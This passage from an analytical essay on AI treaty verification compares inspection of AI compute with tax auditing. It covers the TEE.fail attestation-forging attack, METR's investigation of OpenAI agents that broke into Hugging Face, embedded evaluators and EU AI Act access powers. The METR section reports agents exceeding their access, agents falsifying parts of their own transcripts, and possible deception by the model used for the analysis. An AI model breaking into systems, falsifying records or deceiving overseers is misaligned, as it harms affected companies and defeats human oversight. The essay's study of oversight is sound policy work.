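Tests from 2025 suggest that the loss of speed is tolerable but security is a serious problem. Researchers at ETH Zurich found that confidential computing slowed text generation on H100 chips by 4% to 8%, with smaller losses on larger workloads. A similar loss across the invented site would be 288,000 to 576,000 chip-hours a month. Using the feature only on the computer that analyses the log would lose almost no chip-hours.

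In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. With physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment, they extracted keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations, which let them fake attestations for work on Nvidia's AI chips. Chip makers generally do not claim to protect against such physical attacks. That may be acceptable for a company renting computers from a reputable supplier, but in a treaty inspection the suspect owns the building and can open the servers.

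One reply is to put the analysis computer in a case that both sides have inspected and sealed. Scher and Thiergart discuss adding a secure processor to the AI chips to compare each chip's memory with the declared job. The processor would sit in an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues add that states may not trust the supplier, a likely problem if Chinese inspectors have to rely on an American company's keys.

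Attestation also covers only the program, not the log that the developer gives it.

### Where tax and audit practice fits

| Step | Tax or audit practice | AI developer | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard records | Companies export ledgers in formats such as SAF-T | Developers would export job logs in an agreed format | Good, if states can agree on definitions |
| Completeness | Double entry, bank statements, customers' records | Chip counts, power readings, repeated jobs | Weaker, with few independent records |
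| Running the script | On the company's equipment or on a copy elsewhere | On an offline computer at the site | Good |
| Testing the script | Invented records with known answers | The same | Good for counting, poor for judging purpose |
| Taking the result | A leak may cost the company customers | A leak may help a rival state | Needs coarser results |
| Following up exceptions | The inspector reads invoices | The inspector reads code or agent logs, or repeats a job | Poor, because this exposes the most valuable records |
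| Challenge | Courts that both sides must obey | Experts and deadlines set by the treaty | Weak |

Following up exceptions may be the hardest step to transfer. A tax official can settle a duplicate payment by reading two invoices, which are usually not among the company's most sensitive documents. To settle the question of the 4,500 chips, someone has to rerun part of the job using the developer's code and data. A trusted data centre could do the rerun without showing the code and data to the inspector, but both sides would first have to build one.

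### METR's six days at OpenAI

No AI treaty inspection has taken place, but outsiders have recently examined records inside AI companies. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates such models, sent two staff members and a contractor from another non-profit, Redwood Research, to find out what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation.

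OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI requested, and OpenAI set the period under investigation. The questions did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or the extent of the security failure. OpenAI first offered two days on its premises, then invited the investigators back twice, for six days in total. The investigators spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They could request extracts of data from OpenAI's systems but had no direct access to it, so OpenAI did the initial filtering.

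OpenAI made the first extract by searching for signs of the break-in. It contained about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used a shared message board. The two sets overlapped and totaled about 1,300 transcripts. The second search is a better model for inspections because an outsider can check a simple rule more easily than a hand-picked list of keywords.

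The investigators also had about 1.2 million entries from the message board. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them, and concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This check partly substitutes for double-entry bookkeeping, since each message should appear both on the board and in a transcript. It could not reveal agents that had communicated only elsewhere, just as an auditor who starts from the ledger cannot find transactions that were never entered in it.

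METR estimates that agents had falsified small parts of more than 7% of the transcripts. The cases METR found were obvious, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones. Payroll software does not normally falsify its own records, so this is a new problem for record-keeping. Developers could reduce it by storing logs on a separate system that agents cannot change.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, analyse most of the material, using free computing credits worth about $400,000. Copies of the same model made up roughly 5% of the agents in the attack. METR reports that the model made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and that METR could not rule out deliberate deception. The model also distinguished two categories of messages so poorly that the investigators merged them in a chart. An auditor would hesitate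 to rely on the host's own software in this way, though METR thought the work could not be done in the time available without AI.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and had part of the name one agent chose for itself removed to protect intellectual property. METR could describe the broad terms of the work. It also opened the report with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. This statement is a useful equivalent of an auditor's note about restricted scope. METR took no payment but acknowledges that fear of discouraging future invitations affected some of its decisions about the text.

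### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

Developers have since invited outsiders in for longer. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already given METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In September, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving such access to a METR team, which will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Financial auditors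 face a similar conflict because their clients also pay them.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI says they can receive resources such as source code, training data and saved versions of models, depending on the assessment (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception.

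OpenAI keeps considerable control over these assessments. It can withhold information from Apollo Research because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). It also chooses which employees Apollo's staff may speak to, and METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR had proposed. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

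Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of the September pledge. His criticism seems right on the published terms. The assessors need OpenAI's approval before talking to its staff, whereas an employee doesn't normally need approval to talk to a colleague. The American audit inspectors who went to Hong Kong in 2022 had insisted on choosing their own files and witnesses, which OpenAI's assessors cannot do freely.

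Apollo Research has the right to explain publicly what limited its work. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which draws on auditing in other industries, also proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. This would make assessments easier to compare, though a developer could leave its weakest point out of the claims. The chip-hour inspection has an advantage here because the site has to account for all of its chip-hours.

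### The European Commission's legal powers

The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI were invited, but the European Commission can demand access. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, it may evaluate a general-purpose AI model to investigate systemic risks, or to assess compliance when the developer's documents are not enough. It may appoint independent experts and request access through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The request must state its purpose and reasons and set a deadline, whereas Italian tax inspectors had to provide less than this before 2025.

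Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the fine in the EU's courts. An inspector under this law is therefore backed by a penalty for refusal and a court to settle disputes, neither of which METR had at OpenAI.

The Act gives the Commission access to models, which is different from a right to search the job logs of every data centre. The EU's voluntary code of practice for developers calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't explain what this means in practice. The Act applies to companies that put models on the EU market, so a state laboratory that trained a model in secret and never sold it there would have no reason to fear the fine.
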